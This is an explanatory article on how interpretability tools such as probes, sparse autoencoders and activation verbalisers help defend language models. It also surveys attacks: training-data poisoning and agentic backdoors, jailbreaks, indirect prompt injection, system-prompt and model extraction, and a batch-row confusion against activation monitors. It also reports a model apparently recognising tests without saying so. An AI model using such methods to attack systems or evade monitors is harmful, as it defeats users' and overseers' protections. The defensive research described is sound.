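# Security and interpretability in large language models: how tools for reading a model's internal states help and hurt its defences

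## What interpretability tools read inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each entry in its vocabulary comes next. Chatbots, coding assistants and software agents all run on such models. A program picks a likely continuation, adds it to the text and repeats. The model's output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set by training. An engineer cannot tell from looking at these numbers why the model answered one request and refused another. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), says that developers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Interpretability is the effort to find out what models have learned and why they behave as they do.

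Interpretability matters for security because people attack language models, commonly with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give help it has learned to refuse. A defender with black-box access can judge only from the text of the prompt and the answer. White-box access adds the weights and all the numbers the model computes between prompt and answer. The company that runs a model has this access. So does anyone, including an attacker, who downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights.

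### From text to activations

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It may split a rare word such as "photoperiodism" into several tokens. Barez and colleagues use this example to show a difficulty with tools that work one token at a time. If the tool shows only "photo", its user cannot tell which word the model is processing. The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token, called an embedding, and works only with numbers from that point on.

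Almost all language models are transformers, which means that they consist of a stack of similar layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this stack in a way that much later work has adopted. Each token has a running list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts out as the token's embedding. Every layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. If $h_\ell$ stands for the stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving aside some rescaling,

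$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here Attn is the layer's attention part, MLP is a small network that works on each token separately, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has added its output. The stream at any depth is therefore the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Elhage and colleagues call it a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and what one layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them deletes it.

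An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at a given layer for a given token. It may hold a few hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's activation into a score for each vocabulary entry, then turns the scores into probabilities.

Elhage and colleagues start from a model with no layers, and so no attention, which can predict the next token only from the current one. Such a model can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but not much more. Attention heads, several of which work side by side in each layer, let a model use earlier tokens as well. For each token, a head compares that token's stream with the streams of the tokens up to that point, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and copies over a mixture of information in those proportions. One set of the head's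 parameters determines which tokens it copies from, and another determines what it copies. The activation at the end of a long prompt can therefore carry traces of an instruction from several pages earlier, which a defender may hope to find there.

A single number in an activation often responds to several concepts that have no apparent connection. Researchers therefore look for directions, meaning particular proportions across the whole list of numbers. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to such a direction. The further an activation extends along it, the more strongly the concept is present, and pushing the activation along it should change what the model does. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list many counterexamples. Much of the practical work still relies on it.

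### Four kinds of tool

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property from a model's activations. Its builder runs the model on labelled texts, saves the activations, and fits weights that separate the texts with the property from those without. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes probes that detect conversations in which a mistake by the model could significantly harm the user. The researchers trained simple probes on synthetic examples and tested them on different kinds of real-world data. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models that read the same conversations as text, and they needed far less computation because the monitored model computes its activations anyway. The paper recommends using probes as a first filter that passes suspicious conversations to a slower check that needs more computation.

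Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders can find concepts that nobody has labelled in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary of directions. It is trained to match the original activation closely while keeping as few features active as possible, and these two aims conflict. The dictionary is typically several times longer than the activation, and for large models researchers have extracted millions of features. The features are unnamed, so a person or another language model looks at the passages where each one responds most strongly and infers the concept. In a sentence about a loan, for example, the word "bank" should ideally activate a feature for financial institutions and not one for riverbanks, although the token is the same for both meanings. Barez and colleagues also describe a use closer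 to auditing, in which researchers look for features that respond more strongly after a model has had further training, and then manipulate them to find which ones produce misaligned behaviour.

Researchers can read attention patterns directly from the model, without training a second network. For every token, each attention head assigns weights to the earlier tokens, and researchers can draw these weights as a grid. The best-known pattern is that of induction heads, named by Elhage and colleagues. Suppose a text mentions a person called Ada Quill and later repeats "Ada". At the second "Ada", an induction head puts its weight on "Quill", the token that followed the first "Ada", and so raises the probability that "Quill" comes next. In the small models of that study, which had no MLP layers, induction heads could explain how a model picks up patterns from its own prompt, and they appeared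 only in models with at least two attention layers. A defender might use such a grid to see that an answer drew on a sentence in a web page and hardly at all on the user's request. But Barez and colleagues point out that attention weights correlate only weakly with causal importance, so a high weight needs further investigation.

The newest tools give their results in ordinary language. An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tested theirs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They gave Claude the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and had the verbaliser describe the activation at the line break. The description mentioned a rabbit before Claude had produced any of the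 second line, which ended in "rabbit". Such a description can be understood without a specialist, but this one also quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appears nowhere in the prompt. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plainer account of the work, advises reading descriptions for their themes and checking them by other means. It also reports that describing each activation takes hundreds of tokens of generated text, which is too much to do for every token of a long transcript.

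### Scores for input words, and written reasoning

Other methods explain a model's output without describing the computation in between. Input attribution, the idea behind the widely used techniques SHAP and LIME, scores each part of the input by its influence on the output. One way to get the scores is to remove or replace words and record how the output changes. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) mention in *Interpretation Meets Safety*, a survey of nearly 70 works, that such methods have identified the tokens that set off a poisoned prompt. A high score doesn't show how the model processed the word, however, and the scores themselves may be unreliable. Different methods can give quite different explanations of the same prediction, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which some methods were insensitive to the parameters of the model they were supposed to explain.

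Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is output, generated token by token like any other text, though it can be mistaken for a view of the model's internal states. Lee and colleagues note that explanations of this kind can be unreliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) counts written reasoning as black-box evidence, together with the model's answers. The same update reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If that trend continues, a monitor (a system that checks a model's text or activations and flags what someone should stop or review) will miss more when it has access only to the text.

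Anthropic found an example of this gap when testing whether Claude would take destructive actions, such as deleting important files, during coding work. In 16% of cases, the verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model thought it was being tested, but the model never wrote this down. The verbaliser's descriptions are also text from a language model and can also be wrong. However, they are generated from the model's activations, whereas an explanation in the model's chain of thought is just more of its output.

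### Reading and intervening

If a probe identifies harmful requests with high accuracy, the model's activations contain information from which one can infer that a request is harmful, but that information may not affect whether the model refuses. Barez and colleagues call this the probe causality problem. The probe may have learned something that merely tends to accompany harmfulness, much as common words tend to be certain parts of speech. The information may also be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. A sufficiently flexible probe can even reach high accuracy by exploiting noise.

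To establish a cause, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the behaviour changes with it. The usual method is steering, which adds a direction $v$ to the activation with a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

If the output repeatedly shifts as the researcher predicted, the direction influences it. The researcher can also remove a direction and see whether the behaviour disappears. If the behaviour persists, the result is hard to interpret, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in the property of interest and copies part of the activation from one run into the other.

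Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran this kind of test on the rabbit couplet. They edited the verbaliser's description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". A companion network converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and they added the difference between the two to the model's residual stream at the line break. With strong enough steering, the model dropped "rabbit", and its most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. So the description had captured something the model uses to choose its rhyme, but probably not all of it. The plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens.

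How much causal evidence a defender needs depends on the task. Correlation is enough for an alarm, provided that it also holds for the attacks the alarm will face. Barez and colleagues accept probes on these terms for early detection and triage, but reject them as a basis for judging whether a model is safe. The condition is demanding in security, where defenders often face adaptive attackers, who change their attacks in response to the defence. Explaining why a jailbreak works, or repairing the model so that the jailbreak fails, requires evidence about causes.

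### How good is a detector?

Three measures are very common in this field, and a small invented example illustrates them. A monitor scores ten prompts between 0 and 1, with higher scores for more suspicious prompts. Four of the prompts are attacks and six are harmless.

| Prompt | What it is | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | attack | 0.95 |
| 2 | attack | 0.80 |
| 3 | harmless | 0.70 |
| 4 | attack | 0.60 |
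| 5 | harmless | 0.40 |
| 6 | attack | 0.30 |
| 7 | harmless | 0.20 |
| 8 | harmless | 0.15 |
| 9 | harmless | 0.10 |
| 10 | harmless | 0.05 |

If the monitor blocks every prompt that scores above 0.5, it stops three of the four attacks but also blocks prompt 3, which is harmless. The false positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, is therefore one in six, or 17%. The fourth attack, prompt 6, gets through. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that get the attacker what was sought. It is one in four, or 25%, if the model does what prompt 6 asks, and zero if the model refuses, because the rate measures the whole system and not just the monitor. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the false positive rate to zero but lets two attacks through, so the attack success rate can reach 50%.

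AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless case, so it does not depend on the threshold. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Four attacks and six harmless prompts make 24 pairs. The attack scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/24, or about 0.88.

AUROC summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds, so it can overstate how well the detector works at a strict one. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) fitted directions for harmful intent from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each of twelve small models. The better of two fitting methods reached an average AUROC of 0.982 and the simpler one 0.975. These scores are nearly equal, but with the threshold set so that only 1% of harmless prompts would raise an alarm, the better method caught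 about 80% of the harmful prompts and the simpler one 71%. A safety classifier with nine billion parameters, tested alongside them, had an AUROC of 0.94 and caught 30%. Even at that 1% false-alarm rate, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would flag ten thousand of them.

The false positive rate also depends heavily on which harmless prompts the test uses. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged between 29% and 42% of the harmless but harmful-sounding prompts in an independent set. A threshold chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another. A rate measured on cooking questions and holiday plans is therefore a poor predictor of how often the same probe will flag a nurse's questions about overdoses.

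Barez and colleagues ask about their field, "Does understanding how models work actually make them safer?", and remark that many studies have assumed the answer without testing it. The assumption is even riskier where there are attackers, because people can also use interpretation methods to break a model's guardrails, as Lee and colleagues warn. When does seeing inside a model make it more or less safe from attack?

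## Where a language model can be attacked, and what each attack leaves to be seen

An attack on a language model can start as early as the training data, through a web page that becomes part of it, or as late as the prompt the model is answering. Depending largely on where the attack entered, a defender may find evidence in the weights, the activations or the text, or sometimes only in a log of who asked what.

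Two public classifications cover most of these attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and its March 2025 edition was still current in December 2026. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and by what the attacker controls. The goal may be to make a system unavailable, make it work against its purpose, extract private information, or get help that the system's owner has restricted. The other classification, from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), ranks the ten most serious risks to applications built on language models. Its latest edition, issued in August 2026, drew on hundreds of specialists and thousands of recorded incidents (OWASP, 2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the full order.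 Seven of the ten entries correspond roughly to something an attacker controls in NIST's scheme.

| Point of entry | What the attacker controls (NIST) | Closest risk on the OWASP list, with rank |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Part of the training data | Data and model poisoning (5) |
| Fine-tuning and downloaded weights | The model, or part of its training data | Supply chain (4), data and model poisoning (5) |
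| The user's prompt | Queries | Prompt injection (1) |
| Documents and tool results | Resources that the model reads | Prompt injection (1), vector and embedding weaknesses (9) |
| The serving system | Queries | Unbounded consumption (6) |
| Outputs | Queries | Sensitive information disclosure (2), hidden context exposure (8) |

The other three risks are excessive agency (3), misinformation (7) and improper output handling (10). They concern the damage that follows when a model fails, whether or not an attacker is involved.

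The ranking is based on expert judgement and is a poor guide to how often attacks occur. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would not make the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to companies' efforts to stop such attacks, which keep successful cases out of public databases. That may be right, but the count would be just as low if these attacks seldom did much harm. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September 2026. But in those attacks people use AI against ordinary computer systems, so the rise is little evidence of how often anyone attacks a language model.

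### Training data

A model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web. An attacker who can publish or alter web pages may get some of them into the training set. This is called poisoning, and its usual aim is a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that a poisoner needs a fixed share of the data, which would make large models hard to poison. The study was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the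 data. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and some runs with more or less clean text. The poisoned models were supposed to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, a behaviour the researchers chose because they could measure it without further training. They measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack.

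With 250 documents the attack worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. With 100 it failed. The largest model had read over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and this made almost no difference. A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so for the 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, the poisoned share was

$$\frac{250 \times 1680}{260 \times 10^9} \approx 0.00016\%$$

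An earlier study assumed that the attacker controls 0.1% of the data. For this model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. Far more people could put 250 documents on the web than could put 155,000 there.

Gibberish is only a nuisance, however, and a model normally goes through much more training before release. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. They did not test whether a backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

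A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran that test with a more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models on only clean data to be agents, which are systems that act on a computer as well as answering questions. The backdoor, which was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command on the user's machine, survived this training. When the trigger was a kind of text that can occur in ordinary work, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts. The middle-sized model did so on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model did so on only 10.5%. Success in even one of 32 tries matters because an agent with many users gives an attacker many tries.

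The two studies together do not show that 250 documents are enough to take over an agent. The 0.1% in the second study comes to 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times the amount in the 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried much lower rates, and at 0.0005%, or half a million tokens, the attack still sometimes worked on the largest model.

Ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one 58.3%. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command. Even with the trigger, they seldom did so straight after pretraining, before they had learned to work as agents, so a check at that stage could have missed the backdoor too. The poisoned documents are still in the training set, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding them in such a large collection may be very difficult.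 The other places to look are the weights, which must contain the link between trigger and command, and the activations when the trigger appears. Vassilev and colleagues mention interpretability methods among the proposed ways to look for the backdoor.

### Fine-tuning and downloaded weights

After pretraining, developers fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Outside contractors often supply some of these examples, and a malicious contractor could poison them. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on data that taught it to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Here too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success, and the model still refused harmful requests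 that came without the trigger.

When a company builds on somebody else's model, the attacker may be the model's builder, who has fewer constraints than an outsider. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most studies poison 5% of the training data or less, because an outsider has to avoid the builder's attention. A malicious builder can poison all of it, so a defence that works at 5% may fail on a model downloaded from a stranger. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which backdoors persisted after people downloaded a model and fine-tuned it for their own use.

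The downloader can inspect every weight but learns little from the weights alone. Only someone who also has the version from before the suspect training can compare the two and look for features that now respond more strongly, as Barez and colleagues describe. A cryptographic fingerprint can confirm that the file is the one the publisher released, but not that the publisher was honest. Inspectors also need to examine the exact version that will run. Many users compress a model by storing its weights less precisely, and Vassilev and colleagues report that an attacker can build a model that seems harmless at full precision but becomes harmful when compressed.

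The person who downloads an open-weight model can also be the attacker, and can fine-tune it until it stops refusing requests. The attacker runs the model on private hardware, so no one else can monitor the prompts, answers or activations.

### The user's prompt

Most attackers can only send a model messages and read its replies, and they usually attempt a jailbreak. Vassilev and colleagues trace many jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train models. First, a model learns both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and a prompt can make these two aims conflict. Second, safety training covers a narrower range of language than pretraining does, so a model may understand a request phrased in a form it never learned to refuse.

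The second weakness is the main reason to expect that reading activations will help. A guard that reads only the text may not recognise a disguised request, but the model has to work out what the request means to give useful help, and some of that meaning should then be present in its activations. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions for harmful intent that separated harmful from harmless prompts well, but this alone does not show that they would work against prompts written to defeat them.

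A service that keeps logs has the full conversation after a jailbreak, so it can ban the user or fix the weakness. OWASP classes jailbreaks as prompt injection, which it defines as any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. Other writers, including most who study activations, use "prompt injection" more narrowly for instructions hidden in content that the model reads.

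### Documents and tool results

In this narrower sense of prompt injection, the attacker reaches the model indirectly, by writing a web page, an email or a shared document that someone's assistant may read. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's text as a single stream of tokens and may follow either. The victim is usually the user. Vassilev and colleagues describe demonstrations in which an assistant gave false summaries, concealed certain sources, forwarded private emails or carried out the attacker's task instead of the user's.

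Many applications also search a private collection of documents and add the best matches to the prompt. For the search, they store each document as a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An attacker who can add to the collection can influence which passages the model reads. SC Media adds that when several customers share one system, an attacker may be able to infer what is in another customer's documents despite access controls.

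A complete log will contain the injected instruction, because it is part of the text that the model received. The user may never have seen it, since it can be in a part of the page that a browser does not display. It may also look ordinary, which leaves a detector for harmful content with little evidence. "Forward this to the accounts department" is a normal sentence in an email, and it is an attack only because it came from the wrong person. A defender would need to know whether the model is treating a passage as information or as an order, which depends on its internal processing. The other visible trace is what the agent does, such as sending a message that nobody requested.

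Neither body expects detection to be enough. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP advises developers to assume that someone will eventually get an instruction past the model, and to restrict in advance what the model may do and where its output can go. Vassilev and colleagues likewise suggest that untrusted material should reach a model only through narrow, well-defined interfaces.

### The serving system

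The simplest attack on a service is to overload it. Requests that need a lot of computation can slow it down for everyone or run up the operator's bill. The attack shows up in the traffic records, and per-user quotas are a more obvious remedy than anything inside the model.

An interpretability tool that reads activations to defend a service can itself add a less obvious weakness. To save computation, the software computes the next token for many users' requests together, in a batch that requests constantly join and leave. *Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evidence about a request arrives as one row in a shared block of numbers, and that a new request may take over the row when the old one finishes. If the software attaches a suspicion score to the row instead of the request, it can judge one user's request by another user's score. An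 attacker could try to cause this by sending many requests of different lengths. Each prompt might look normal, and the mistake would show only in records of which evidence led to which decision.

Zhang and colleagues assume that nobody has broken into the serving system. An intruder there could presumably switch off the monitor.

### Copying data, prompts and models from the outputs

Models memorise some of their training data, and an attacker can sometimes get them to repeat it. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that recovered phone numbers and email addresses, and a case in which researchers extracted parts of *New York Times* articles after supplying a single sentence. Larger models tend to be more vulnerable to exact reconstruction of their training data, and attackers who already know more can extract more. These examples show that the risk exists, but they are from 2024 or earlier,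 so they are not a good measure of how often current models leak.

Attackers can also try to extract the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's message. In one experiment, a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of system prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. OWASP now lists system prompt leakage as a separate risk and, according to SC Media, tells developers to keep passwords and other secrets out of these instructions.

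Attackers can also copy parts of the model. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers with only black-box access to commercial models worked out how many numbers the models' activations contain. The researchers also recovered, up to some mathematical ambiguity, the final layer, which turns an activation into scores for the vocabulary. This is a small fraction of a model, but the companies had not published it.

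How easily a defender can spot these attacks depends on what they can compare the output with. An operator knows its own instructions and can search each answer for them, although Vassilev and colleagues consider such defences unproven. Memorised text is harder to recognise without the training data, which usually only the developer has. Copying a model may take a long series of queries, none of them harmful in itself, so a probe for harmful intent would probably not flag any one of them. The pattern of queries across a whole account is better evidence.

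### What attackers can reach and what they know

Vassilev and colleagues use "white-box" more strictly than interpretability researchers do, reserving it for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its training data. By their definition, someone who has downloaded an open-weight model but does not know its training data is a grey-box attacker, between white-box and black-box. Black-box access also varies. Some services return only text, while others also return token probabilities or let customers fine-tune the model, which gives an attacker more information or control.

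Keeping a model's weights secret gives it only limited protection. An attacker can develop an attack using white-box access to an open-weight model, and the attack sometimes also works on a closed one. Knowledge of the defence doesn't depend on access to the model's internals either, since a user who can only type prompts may have read a paper that describes the monitor in detail.

Adaptive attackers, who use what they know about a defence to defeat it, are the hardest case for any detector, and researchers have often left them out of their tests. Vassilev and colleagues describe published defences that did well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. They want researchers who propose a defence to seriously try to break it, and note that this work is slow and often neglected in evaluations. They also cite a theoretical result by the computer scientist Florian Tramèr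 that detecting manipulated inputs is equivalent to classifying them correctly despite the manipulation. Adding a detector to a vulnerable model therefore does not avoid the original difficulty, and there is no obvious reason a detector that reads activations would be an exception.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how their framework operates, but they test it on standard collections of jailbreaks and openly leave resistance to adaptive attackers to the builders of the individual detectors. Success rates on such collections are best read as results against attackers who have not yet adapted to the defence.

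### What each layer of defence can see

Operators generally combine several defences. Zhang and colleagues compare four layers, which differ in the information available to them and when they can use it.

| Layer | What it can see | When it acts | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| External text guard | Text entering and leaving the model | Before the model starts, and after it has written something | Can judge an answer only once the model has written it |
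| Instructions in the prompt | Nothing; they are text for the model to follow | Before generation | Share the model's context with the attacker's text |
| Alignment training | Nothing at the time of the attack | Before deployment | The model's provider decides what it covers |
| Defence that reads activations | The computation behind each token | During generation, before the service releases the token | Works only for behaviour that the activations represent |

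An operator may want a model to refuse to give working instructions for breaking into computers. Alignment training may already make the model reluctant, but the provider chose what it should refuse, and changing that takes more training. The operator can easily add an instruction to the prompt. Both measures make a refusal more likely, but neither includes a check that would raise an alert if the model complied anyway.

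The other two layers do check. A text guard is a separate model with its own knowledge, so it can catch something that the main model fails to identify as dangerous. The operator can also replace it without changing the main model. But Vassilev and colleagues warn that guards can be attacked too and may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor.

A defence that reads activations can stop an answer before the user sees any of it, and it adds little computation. But if the model's activations do not distinguish a dangerous request from a harmless one, a probe cannot detect the danger, however well it is trained. The operator also needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a model through a text-only service cannot use the method. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose it as an addition to other layers of defence, not a replacement. Their study covers only single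 questions from a user, and leaves out long conversations, retrieved documents and tool results.

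## Detecting misuse from a model's activations

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI each described in 2026 a system that uses probes to detect misuse from a model's activations. Anthropic's system is meant to prevent people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other two are meant to detect help with cyberattacks, which is harder to distinguish from legitimate use because a person repairing a security flaw and a person exploiting it may ask nearly the same question. A probe that can separate two tidy collections of prompts is still far from a working safeguard, because in a commercial service it has to classify conversations of any length, often while the model is still writing, and disrupt very few users.

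### From labelled conversations to an alarm

As for any probe, the developer needs labelled examples and the model's activations on them. The examples here are exchanges, meaning a user's messages together with the model's replies, and the labels are "harmful" and "harmless". Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, join the activations from all layers into one long list for each token. Let $\psi_t$ stand for this list at position $t$. The probe multiplies every number in the list by a learned weight, then adds up the products and a constant:

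$$z_t = w^\top \psi_t + b$$

The result is a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

$$p_t = \sigma(z_t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

Logits of −3, 0 and 3 become 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until harmful exchanges tend to score high and harmless ones low.

Scores for single tokens are noisy. The word "toxin" in a student's essay might push the score up for a moment and block a harmless answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore train the probe on the average of the latest $M$ logits, with $M = 16$:

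$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

Suppose that fifteen tokens have a logit of −4 and one jumps to 6. On its own, the jump would give a probability of 0.998. The average is about −3.4, which gives 0.03. If twelve of the sixteen tokens score 6, the average is 3.5 and the probability 0.97. When the probe is in use, the developers replace this average with an exponential moving average,

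$$m_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\, m_{t-1}$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and older tokens count for less and less. The server then has to keep only one number per conversation.

The labels cause a further difficulty, because a label covers a whole exchange and the probe gives a score at every token. Imagine two conversations that open with the same 300 tokens about laboratory glassware. One goes on to ask for a nerve agent and the other stays harmless. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 0.5 throughout the shared opening, since half of the examples that begin this way carry the label "harmful". But the opening is harmless in both. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues let the probe's own scores decide how much each token counts:

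$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \lambda_t\, \ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

Here $y$ is the label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the probability moves away from the label. $\tau$ controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores. With the paper's setting of $\tau = 1$, a token with an averaged logit of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with −3. In a harmful conversation, the probe can therefore score the opening about glassware as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as it scores high somewhere later. A high score anywhere in a harmless conversation brings a heavy penalty, which suits a system where a single alarm cuts off the rest of the answer. In the paper's tests, probes with both the averaging and the weighting let through the fewest jailbreaks, and probes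 with neither let through the most.

The last step is to choose a threshold. For these tests the researchers set it so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The weights $w$ fit the activations of one model, so a developer normally trains a new probe for each model it releases.

### What a probe costs

A probe that reads all layers has one weight for each number in $\psi_t$, and each weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token. For a model with $L$ layers and $d$ numbers in each activation, the probe therefore needs $2Ld$ operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues calculate about 377,000 for 46 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. A separate classifier with $N$ parameters needs roughly $2N$ operations per token, so even a small one with four billion parameters needs about eight billion,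 more than 20,000 times as many. The probe needs so few because it reuses activations that the guarded model has already computed.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic found in an earlier paper, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model it guarded. The probe in the 2026 paper did better. It read Claude Sonnet 4's activations and was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people whom a developer asks to attack its own system. It let through about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than a text classifier built on a small internal model and nearly as few as one built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. The full probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the text classifiers did, which is a drawback in a system that screens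 for biology and chemistry.

### Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic's previous system judged prompts and answers separately, and red-teamers found attacks in which neither half looked harmful on its own. A classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt resisted attacks better but used 50% more compute. Anthropic then adopted a cascade, in which a detector that needs little compute screens everything and a larger one checks only what the first flags. The 2025 work on probes for high-stakes conversations had recommended the same order. OpenAI also uses this order to detect misbehaviour by its own agents. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of OpenAI's internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews what the agents did.

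In the final version of Anthropic's system, a linear probe reads every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the text, and the system combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe's threshold can be low, because exceeding it only triggers a second check. The probe's score is also worth including in the final decision, because the two detectors tend to make different mistakes. On the red-team exchanges, the probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less about which attempts were most suspicious than two text classifiers did. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier let through fewer attacks than using either alone. The researchers chose the weights for this combination using the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights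 did nearly as well.

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the cascade in a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic without acting on the scores. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic on to the classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues compare the cascade with three earlier designs.

| System | Computation, relative to the previous generation | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team attempts | Production traffic refused |
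|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation (separate input and output classifiers) | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for whole exchanges | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is clearly large, but the reduction in refusals is less certain. The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first such system in 2025. By the paper's own figures, however, a more recent version of that system refused only 0.073%, and two intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

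The final system is probably at least as robust as the others, but eight vulnerabilities in all are too few to rank the last three systems. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system, trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. A vulnerability counts as high-risk if the attack gets answers to at least six of the eight questions, each with at least half the useful detail that an unguarded model would give. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight. The same number of attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities at the previous generation's rate, and about 1.7 at the rate of the cascade with two text classifiers. But if the attempts were independent, testing a system no stronger than the previous generation would still turn up one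 or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed over the course of testing.

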